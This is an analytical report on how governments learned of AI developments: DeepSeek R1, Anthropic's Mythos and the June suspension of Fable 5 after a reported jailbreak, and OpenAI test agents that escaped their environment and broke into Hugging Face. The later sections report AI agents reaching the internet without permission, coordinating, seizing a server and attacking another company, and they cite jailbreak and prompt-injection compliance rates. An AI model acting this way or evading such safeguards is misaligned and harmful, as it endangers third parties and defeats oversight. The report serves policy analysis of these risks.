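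DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by giving it questions with checkable answers, having it attempt each one many times, and adjusting it to make the successful attempts more likely, repeating this for thousands of steps. OpenAI's o1 did better than R1 on six of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek published scores for both. R1 cost $2.20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, against $60 for o1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* concludes that DeepSeek had gradually developed most of the ingredients during 2024.

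### Who was surprised

The stock market took a week to react. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about $589 billion in value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors feared that companies would need far fewer chips if a good model could be trained so cheaply. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry that day. On 28 January, 33 days after V3 became public, his press secretary said the National Security Council was looking into what R1 meant for national security.

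Langan Riekhof and Lin found that R1 was a strategic shock to American policymakers but not to most AI researchers. They blame two failures. First, officials rarely talked to researchers in universities and companies, who had a more accurate picture of Chinese progress. Second, people who studied China assumed that the country could not get far without the most advanced chips. They did not consider that Chinese engineers might write software to work around the weaknesses of the chips they had. This practice was decades old but had fallen out of favour while computing power kept getting cheaper.

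The evidence on researchers is thinner than the evidence on officials. Langan Riekhof and Lin support the claim with a discussion among Stanford faculty, not a survey. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article written soon afterwards, reports that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American AI developers said they were surprised. But SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, points out in *DeepSeek Debates* that it had been writing about the company for months and that only the hype was new. The people who had read DeepSeek's papers were probably not surprised, but many others in the field, including some executives, had probably not read them.

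The Cipher Brief lists signs that intelligence analysts could have noticed. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, including details such as the size of its offices. Hangzhou offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year in computing vouchers. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024.

An analyst could not have used most of these signs to tell which company would succeed, because many Chinese start-ups had flattering press and new offices, and the vouchers were open to every developer in the city. The article concedes that some might call this a search for a needle in a haystack. The papers and the V3 release were much better evidence because they were free and in English, and they contained a measurable result that conflicted with what officials believed about China.

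The Cipher Brief mainly argues that American intelligence agencies should spend more effort on foreign technology with no direct military use. It recommends that the National Intelligence Council assess each year which technologies will matter most, and that the agencies base their collection priorities on those assessments. It also wants to turn a small office under the director of national intelligence into a centre for technology and economic intelligence. Its most practical proposal concerns contact with American companies. Analysts must clear heavy bureaucratic hurdles before approaching one, because the agencies treat the conversation as collecting foreign intelligence. An analyst might have needed permission to ask an engineer whether V3's numbers were plausible.

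### How far below the limits R1 was

Epoch AI estimated R1's training compute from DeepSeek's own papers. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and about 37 billion of its parameters, or weights, were active for each one. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the text and four to work out the corrections. So the main training run needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

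The first round of the later reasoning training added about 0.6 × 10²⁴. If a second round needed the same amount, the total would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI had to guess how many questions DeepSeek used at each step, and the reasoning figures could be double the true values.

On these numbers, R1 was at between a third and a half of the European limit and less than a twentieth of the American one. Even if the reasoning estimate was much too low, R1 would still have been under both limits.

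It would have escaped the reporting duties for other reasons too. The American duty had ended that day, and the bureau's proposed version applied only to people and companies in the United States or organised under its law. Under the order, American cloud companies were also to report foreigners who trained large models on their computers, but that plan used the same 10²⁶ limit, and DeepSeek had its own cluster. The European duty was still six months from taking effect. If it had been in force, the Commission could have designated R1 for its popularity, because DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in more than 120 countries within days, but European leaders had already heard of it by then.

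A lower limit would not have helped much. Meta put the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The European limit would therefore have covered Meta's model but not V3, which matched or beat it with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI attributes V3's advantage over a smaller Llama model, which used about twice as much compute as V3, to better algorithms. Cutting the European limit to 10²⁴ would have covered R1 but also many weaker models. In signal detection terms, the compute scale had lost sensitivity, because equally capable models now differed widely in training compute.

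Heim and Koessler had partly anticipated this. They cited evidence that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. If R1's reasoning training helped that much, R1 was equivalent to a model trained with between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European limit but below the American one. They suggested that regulators could add a safety margin of about ten times for such gains, but a margin wide enough for every future technique would produce many needless reports. In June 2026 the United States chose a threshold based on what a model can do.

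### A miss about China and a false alarm about chips

American intelligence agencies most likely missed DeepSeek. Officials of two administrations said they were surprised, and nobody has published a warning that reached them. But some of the evidence is classified, and the agencies may have reported on V3 in a paper that no senior official read. Langan Riekhof and Lin also note that leaders can be surprised even after a warning, if it came too early or seemed improbable.

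The failure to alert leaders to V3 probably did fairly little harm, because they could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing a model. With a month's notice, they could have reviewed their assumptions about export controls and had an explanation ready when the market fell. That is a modest benefit, but adding a paragraph to the president's morning reading would have taken very little effort. V3 justified that paragraph because it undermined a belief on which American policy rested, though it did not justify a CRITIC, since no harm was imminent.

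Langan Riekhof and Lin go further and call R1 a strategic technological surprise, which by their definition requires a major response. It is unclear whether R1 prompted one. Trump had already ordered his advisers to write a national AI plan on 23 January 2025, four days before the crash, though DeepSeek gave them a stronger reason to include foreign models in it.

The market's reaction resembled a false alarm, though it was not an escalation to leaders. The $5.6 million covered only the computing time for V3's final training run, not failed experiments, staff or overheads. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated the figure. It attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's profit margins, and judged DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. SemiAnalysis observed that investors had gone in a month from worrying that bigger models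 were no longer improving to worrying that models were improving too fast, and that both were supposedly bad for Nvidia. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

DeepSeek's R1 ended the belief that China could not produce competitive AI models. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, though they are still some months behind the American frontier. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* goes too far in arguing that R1 disproved, within a single news cycle, the assumption that frontier AI needed massive computing infrastructure under American control. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 American-designed chips, and the American companies went on building larger clusters.

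### Testing foreign models

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, assigned the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to examine foreign models. CAISI was to compare the abilities of American and adversary systems, track how widely people were adopting foreign ones, and look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign influence. It was also to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. A separate task addressed January's failure more directly. The intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office were to gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security.

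CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models, R1, an updated R1 from May and the newer V3.1, against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 sets of tests, and found the following:

- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
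- GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
- With a common trick for getting past safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
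- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Party's misleading claims.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless risen by almost 1,000 per cent since January. The security results mostly measured how well each company had trained its models to refuse, which matters to a business choosing a supplier. The first two findings were more useful to a president because they bore on the January fears that China had caught up at far lower cost. They favoured the American companies, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were only weeks old, so the comparison is little help in judging who would have won in January.

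The evaluation also came eight months after the shock it would have helped to explain. CAISI can test a Chinese model once the developer lets people use or download it, but has no right to see it earlier, though it sometimes sees American models before release. Warning before a release would have to come from the other task in the plan, gathering intelligence on foreign projects. The plan names the agencies responsible but sets no threshold for telling the president, so an analyst who finds a paper like the one on V3 must still decide whether it is worth reporting.

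## Claude Mythos and the June suspension order, April to June 2026

Officials in Washington learned about Claude Mythos Preview from its maker, Anthropic, rather than by searching research papers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it to the public. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but in testing it had found thousands of unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. When testers directed it to write attack code, the code worked at the first attempt in more than 83 per cent of cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. It was also the first AI model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network from start to finish. The imaginary analyst in the first section had to decide whether to phone in almost exactly this result.

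Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a similar tool. At a public conference, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a strategic warning in the traditional sense, predicting that other companies would have such systems within a few months and that Chinese models anyone could download would follow a year to a year and a half later. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes his prediction.

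### Who in government heard before the release

An unnamed Anthropic official told Defense One (2026) that the company had briefed senior officials across the government on what Mythos Preview could do in attack and defence. They included officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants. The Anthropic official said bringing the government in early had been "a priority from the start". Another person said NSA analysts were casually chatting about the model. Anthropic also said publicly that it was discussing the model with US officials.

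Anthropic's relations with the administration were bad at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had responded by designating it a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using its products, though a judge had blocked that instruction in March. An official who passed on Anthropic's warning could appear to be taking its side. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) described the subject as a "hot potato" for Trump's officials.

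Officials also had reason to discount the warning, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic who was until recently the White House's AI adviser, said on his podcast that with Anthropic one always had to ask whether the alarm was a tactic, but he judged this one to be "more on the real side". Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, supported his view. The institute rated Mythos Preview substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before.

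### The vice president and the bank chiefs

Vice President JD Vance received the warning in a White House briefing, according to the Wall Street Journal report *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the reporters that the briefing helped to alarm him. In April Vance held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. He told them that attackers with such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments were not equipped to defend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined the call.

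The date of the call is uncertain. Varghese's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* relays a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent questioned company heads a week before the release, which would be around the end of March. That report's list of participants includes the heads of the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike but leaves out Elon Musk of SpaceX. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts the call after the release, in the week when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had got into Mythos. There were probably two calls. If CNBC's sources were right about the first, Vance was asking about the danger before the public knew of the model.

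The evidence for the bank meeting is stronger. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not come. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported the meeting, citing unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, then confirmed it on television. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he said that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them".

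Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Including him was a sensible way to handle a warning from a company that much of the government distrusted, because he had no part in the quarrel and the Fed's examiners know how banks work.

Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the limited release as its own decision. Both accounts may be true, but in Hassett's, the government had a power over the release that no law provided. In June the two sides had to find out how far that power extended.

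On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". An unnamed Trump adviser explained how it came about in Axios's *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*: "Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama. So this got elevated to Susie." The adviser's account suggests that Wiles took up the matter far more because officials were fighting over Anthropic than because of any test result. Trump told reporters he had "no idea" the meeting had taken place.

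### The Bank of England's response

Britain's central bank handled the same warning through an existing committee. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said at Columbia University in New York on 15 April that Mythos posed a risk to cybersecurity. The Next Web reported that the Bank's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group was arranging an emergency briefing for the heads of the country's eight largest banks, with the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre also attending. Canada's finance ministry, central bank and major banks had met on 10 April.

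The British response came about a week after the American one, but more of it was public, and the people who run Britain's cyber defences were due to attend the meeting. Neither government ordered anyone to do anything. A needless meeting would have taken an afternoon of some bankers' time, so neither needed strong evidence to call one.

The April escalation was a success by the definitions used for earlier cases. The ability was real, leaders heard of it before or around the time of the release, and they could respond usefully by making the owners of important systems look for flaws. In June Anthropic reported that its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

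### Bessent, Cairncross and the agencies in between

The White House had put Cairncross in charge of its response to Mythos. His control over who could use the model frustrated officials who wanted more say, according to Ramkumar and colleagues, while Bessent thought he was too slow. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of the dispute on several unnamed officials. Bessent feared for critical infrastructure and the banks, and he and Cairncross also disagreed about who was responsible for what.

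By mid-June the clash had grown worse. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency, according to sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, denied on the record that there was any rift and said the two were "working closely together". The accounts from several outlets are detailed and consistent, which makes them more believable than the denial.

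The two men had different thresholds for the same evidence, probably in part because of their jobs. The public would have blamed the Treasury secretary if hackers had used Mythos to break into a bank, while the blame for a government overreaction to an American product would have fallen on more people.

Rivalry also decided which agencies could examine the model. On 19 April, Axios's *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos even though its parent department, the Pentagon, called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two days later, Axios's *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the main civilian cyber agency, did not have the model. In June an official told Defense One that CISA had received access only about a week earlier, and that Cairncross's office had still not set clear parameters for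 using the model. The Next Web's earlier report that CISA was already testing Mythos was therefore probably wrong.

The warning therefore reached leaders weeks before the specialists below them could check it. The government warned the heads of the biggest banks on 7 April. Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs of the federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The agency that helps the owners of power plants and water systems was still waiting.

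### Four days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, which was available to everyone, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners. A week earlier Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for companies to show such models to the government before release.

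Anthropic had done roughly what the order asked. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

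On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the administration that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had also told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites sources familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call officials had scheduled about something else, and that the officials urged him to take it to Bessent. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. Amazon won't say which account is right.

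What followed took about a day. The basis for each step varies a good deal:

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent | Unnamed sources, several outlets |
| Thursday evening, Friday morning | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Bessent, Cairncross, Wiles and others meet | Unnamed officials, Cai and Haslett |
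| About 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Sources close to Anthropic |
| Afternoon | Anthropic's chief executive has three calls with about six senior officials | Unnamed officials, Cai and Haslett |
| 5:21 p.m. | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reaches Anthropic | On the record, Anthropic |
| By about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone | On the record from Anthropic, except for the hour |

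Lutnick's order required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. A US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that Lutnick acted at Trump's direction. The official also said that when Amodei called back to say the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

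The most important disagreement about Friday is whether officials asked for Anthropic's cooperation before giving orders. A senior White House official said they had been "begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic said they received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The first request for Amodei came at about noon, according to a person close to Anthropic, and the letter came a little after five. That left time for hours of talks, but it does not show whether officials were asking or giving orders. Both accounts agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn, and that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not agree to withdraw it.

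### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington by Sunday. According to an official cited by Axios, CAISI and the NSA told the company that its first changes were not good enough, and it made more. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

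Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that it had already accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, by setting its safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, and that it had widened this margin for Fable.

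Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw and DW described, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

### The administration's case

Sacks gave the fullest defence of the order in a post the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separated a consumer product from Mythos's full hacking abilities. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports his argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Anthropic had said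 that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

One unnamed official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Others complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had taken the report seriously, and a senior official accused it of "recklessness" in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

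The complaint about attitude is weak evidence of danger, because a company can be dismissive about a trivial problem. But it could still affect a decision, since an official who cannot judge the technique himself will look at how carefully the company responds. The White House saw Amodei's request for time as indifference from a man who had compared his own technology to a nuclear bomb.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, gave the only detailed account under his own name. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His account does not explain what changed between 9 and 12 June. Officials had been testing Fable for weeks and,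 by Anthropic's account, had raised no objection by 9 June. The new information that arrived in those three days was Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but did not say whether the tests came before the letter.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the letter contained no details of the concern. It concluded from a demonstration that the technique had found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that no company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that if withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass became the general standard, the whole industry would have to stop releasing models.

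By 30 June Anthropic had tested the central claim. According to Amazon's report, Fable had identified several flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If that is right, an attacker who bypassed Fable's safeguards in this way gained nothing that other models could not provide.

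Anthropic had a large financial stake in this conclusion and chose the tests, but the conclusion has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and told Axios that the official reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, although the accounts of the dispute include no public confirmation from CAISI.

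### Other reported motives

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House also had suspicions about a group linked to China. Retellings differ on what the group did. According to Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, it had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. Tom's Hardware wrote that the group had gained access to Mythos, which raised the prospect that someone would copy the model's abilities. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

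An older, related grievance concerned access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, The Washington Post reported that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecoms firm promptly when asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

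The terms of the order fit these worries better than they fit the bypass. Mythos 5 went only to chosen partners and had never relied on Fable's full safeguards, so concern about who the partners were would have been a reason to suspend it, but a flaw in those safeguards was not. The legal grounds also fit these worries, since Lutnick relied partly on a rule about goods reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But officials may have wanted to control the underlying model in both its forms, and they lifted the controls after Anthropic had fixed the bypass, as Sacks had said they would.

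The NSA's own tests may also have made officials more nervous. On 11 June, the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him that Mythos got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also reports a narrower account that an unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press. The official said intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own networks as an exercise and it had identified weaknesses within hours, but did not say that it had exploited them. Neither account shows whether people could get the same results from Fable, because both concern Mythos without safeguards.

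Some critics suspected that the order was revenge. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, wrote that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that separation less clear by mentioning the order alongside his department's break with the company, which he called "the right move", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026).

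### Was it a false alarm?

Jassy's call was reasonable even if the bypass was trivial. Fable's underlying model was dangerous, and a call to a cabinet secretary takes so little time that it is worth making on weak evidence. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and the call harmed that investment, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, but Friday evening's order named only one company. Officials said this was because no other model had reached Mythos's level.

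The finding was probably a false alarm, because the public evidence suggests it gave attackers nothing new. Officials who explained the order offered no comparison with weaker models, the one test that could have answered Anthropic. They may have evidence they cannot publish. A confirmed Chinese intrusion would change this conclusion, but in that case the intrusion, rather than the finding, would have needed the president's attention.

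The number of companies that called officials should have added little to the evidence. Fox Business wrote that Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround, but Axios reported only that the other five had called officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak. If the five were passing on Amazon's result, the six calls should count as one piece of evidence, as should the many signs of Egypt's exercise in 1973.

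The way the episode ended doesn't settle the matter either. The administration can say that the order produced a better safeguard, while Anthropic can say that the safeguard mostly blocks routine defensive work. If Axios' source is right, CAISI and the NSA rejected the first repairs, so their experts thought the flaw should be fixed properly, but they may not have thought that fixing it justified a worldwide shutdown.

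A short delay would have helped, because checking whether GPT-5.5 could do the same things would have taken hours or days. Amodei was asking for time. Waiting would have been a mistake only if someone was already using the bypass to do harm, so the government's case depends more on its unexplained suspicion about China than its officials' public remarks suggest.

The two sides also had no shared scale for measuring the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own figures, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on added ability, but on 12 June officials had no agreed reason to ask about that.

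### What the critics feared

Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the power he used. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department the authority it was now claiming. They accepted that the model's hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

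Foreign politicians noticed that Washington could switch off a tool their hospitals and companies were using. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that, a week before the order made Anthropic cut off America's allies, a presidential memorandum had told American agencies to make sure that no company could cut them off from an AI system they relied on.

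The most serious criticism for escalation came from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. The April escalation had worked because Anthropic volunteered what it knew. If a company expects a finding to cost it weeks of sales, it has a reason to describe the finding mildly or search less thoroughly. An Amazon engineer said staff joked that the company had "snitched". But companies also saw that the government might hear about a flaw from someone else first, which gives them a reason to report it themselves. It is too early to know which effect is stronger.

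### Two routes to the same officials

| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The developer, before release | An investor and customer, two days after release |
| Speed | Days to reach leaders, eight weeks to an executive order | About a day from call to order |
| Evidence seen | Company briefings, then tests by a British government institute | One outside report, with a check by the NSA |
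| Who could object first | Officials, industry and the president's allies, for weeks | Anthropic, by telephone, for one afternoon |
| Result | Warnings to banks, voluntary limits on access | Both models offline worldwide for over two weeks |

The slow pace in April had drawbacks. Bessent was right that owners of critical systems needed help quickly, yet the White House postponed its executive order more than once while CISA went without the model. But the delay gave sceptics time to be heard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, attacked Hassett's suggestion that the government approve models as it approves drugs, and the final order was voluntary.

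In June nobody had the job of arguing the other side. Bessent, who took the call, does not oversee AI testing and had complained for weeks that the government was too slow, so he was likely to be receptive to an alarming report. The testers who knew Fable's safeguards best worked in Lutnick's department, but the published accounts of Friday's meeting and calls do not mention any of them taking part.

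Kessler confirmed to the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Lutnick had instead issued a letter informing one company that it now needed a licence. Kessler said the law does not require the departments to sign off on such a letter.

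## The Hugging Face break-in and duties to report incidents, July 2026 onward

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for developers. For a week, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI was unaware that its models had attacked anyone. After the June order against Anthropic, critics had feared that AI companies would tell the government less. The break-in tested that fear, because American law probably did not require OpenAI to report anything.

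### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | Saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | Found that agents had taken control of an internal server |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face | Detected the break-in, told law enforcement and published a notice on the 16th |
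| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 20 July | Both companies | Connected the break-in to OpenAI's models |
| By 21 July | Trump administration and European Commission | Heard from OpenAI before the public did |
| 21 July | The public | Read OpenAI's announcement |

The entries for May to early July come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. After the 5 July alert, engineers took the server offline, rebuilt it and removed some of the weaknesses the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

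OpenAI's responders mostly treated each alert as a technical fault to repair. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realize at the time that agents were coordinating with one another. Field reporters under the CRITIC system sent every odd sign to headquarters, whereas OpenAI's staff assessed each one locally. Halting the tests for longer would have delayed some research, but that harm is small compared with a break-in at another company, so the threshold for telling senior leaders should have been low.

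OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, so success on the same incident is a weak test of the system.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agent used. It had reported the attack to unnamed law enforcement agencies, so some officials knew of it before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. An analyst who read the notice on 16 July would have had to consider that the attacker might be a criminal gang or a foreign state. The CRITIC directive is mainly about foreign threats, so there was a better case for alerting the president while the attacker was unknown than after OpenAI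 had identified itself.

On 19 July a new alert prompted OpenAI to investigate further. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July, calling the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

There is less evidence about when governments found out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before the announcement. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the briefing probably took place that day or the next. The evidence is stronger for the European Commission, whose senior officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before publication, according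 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*.

*White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Reuters, 2026) cites a White House official who said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. Neither American account mentions a briefing for Trump. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees only after the announcement. By 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House had proposed a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down a model that was out of control.

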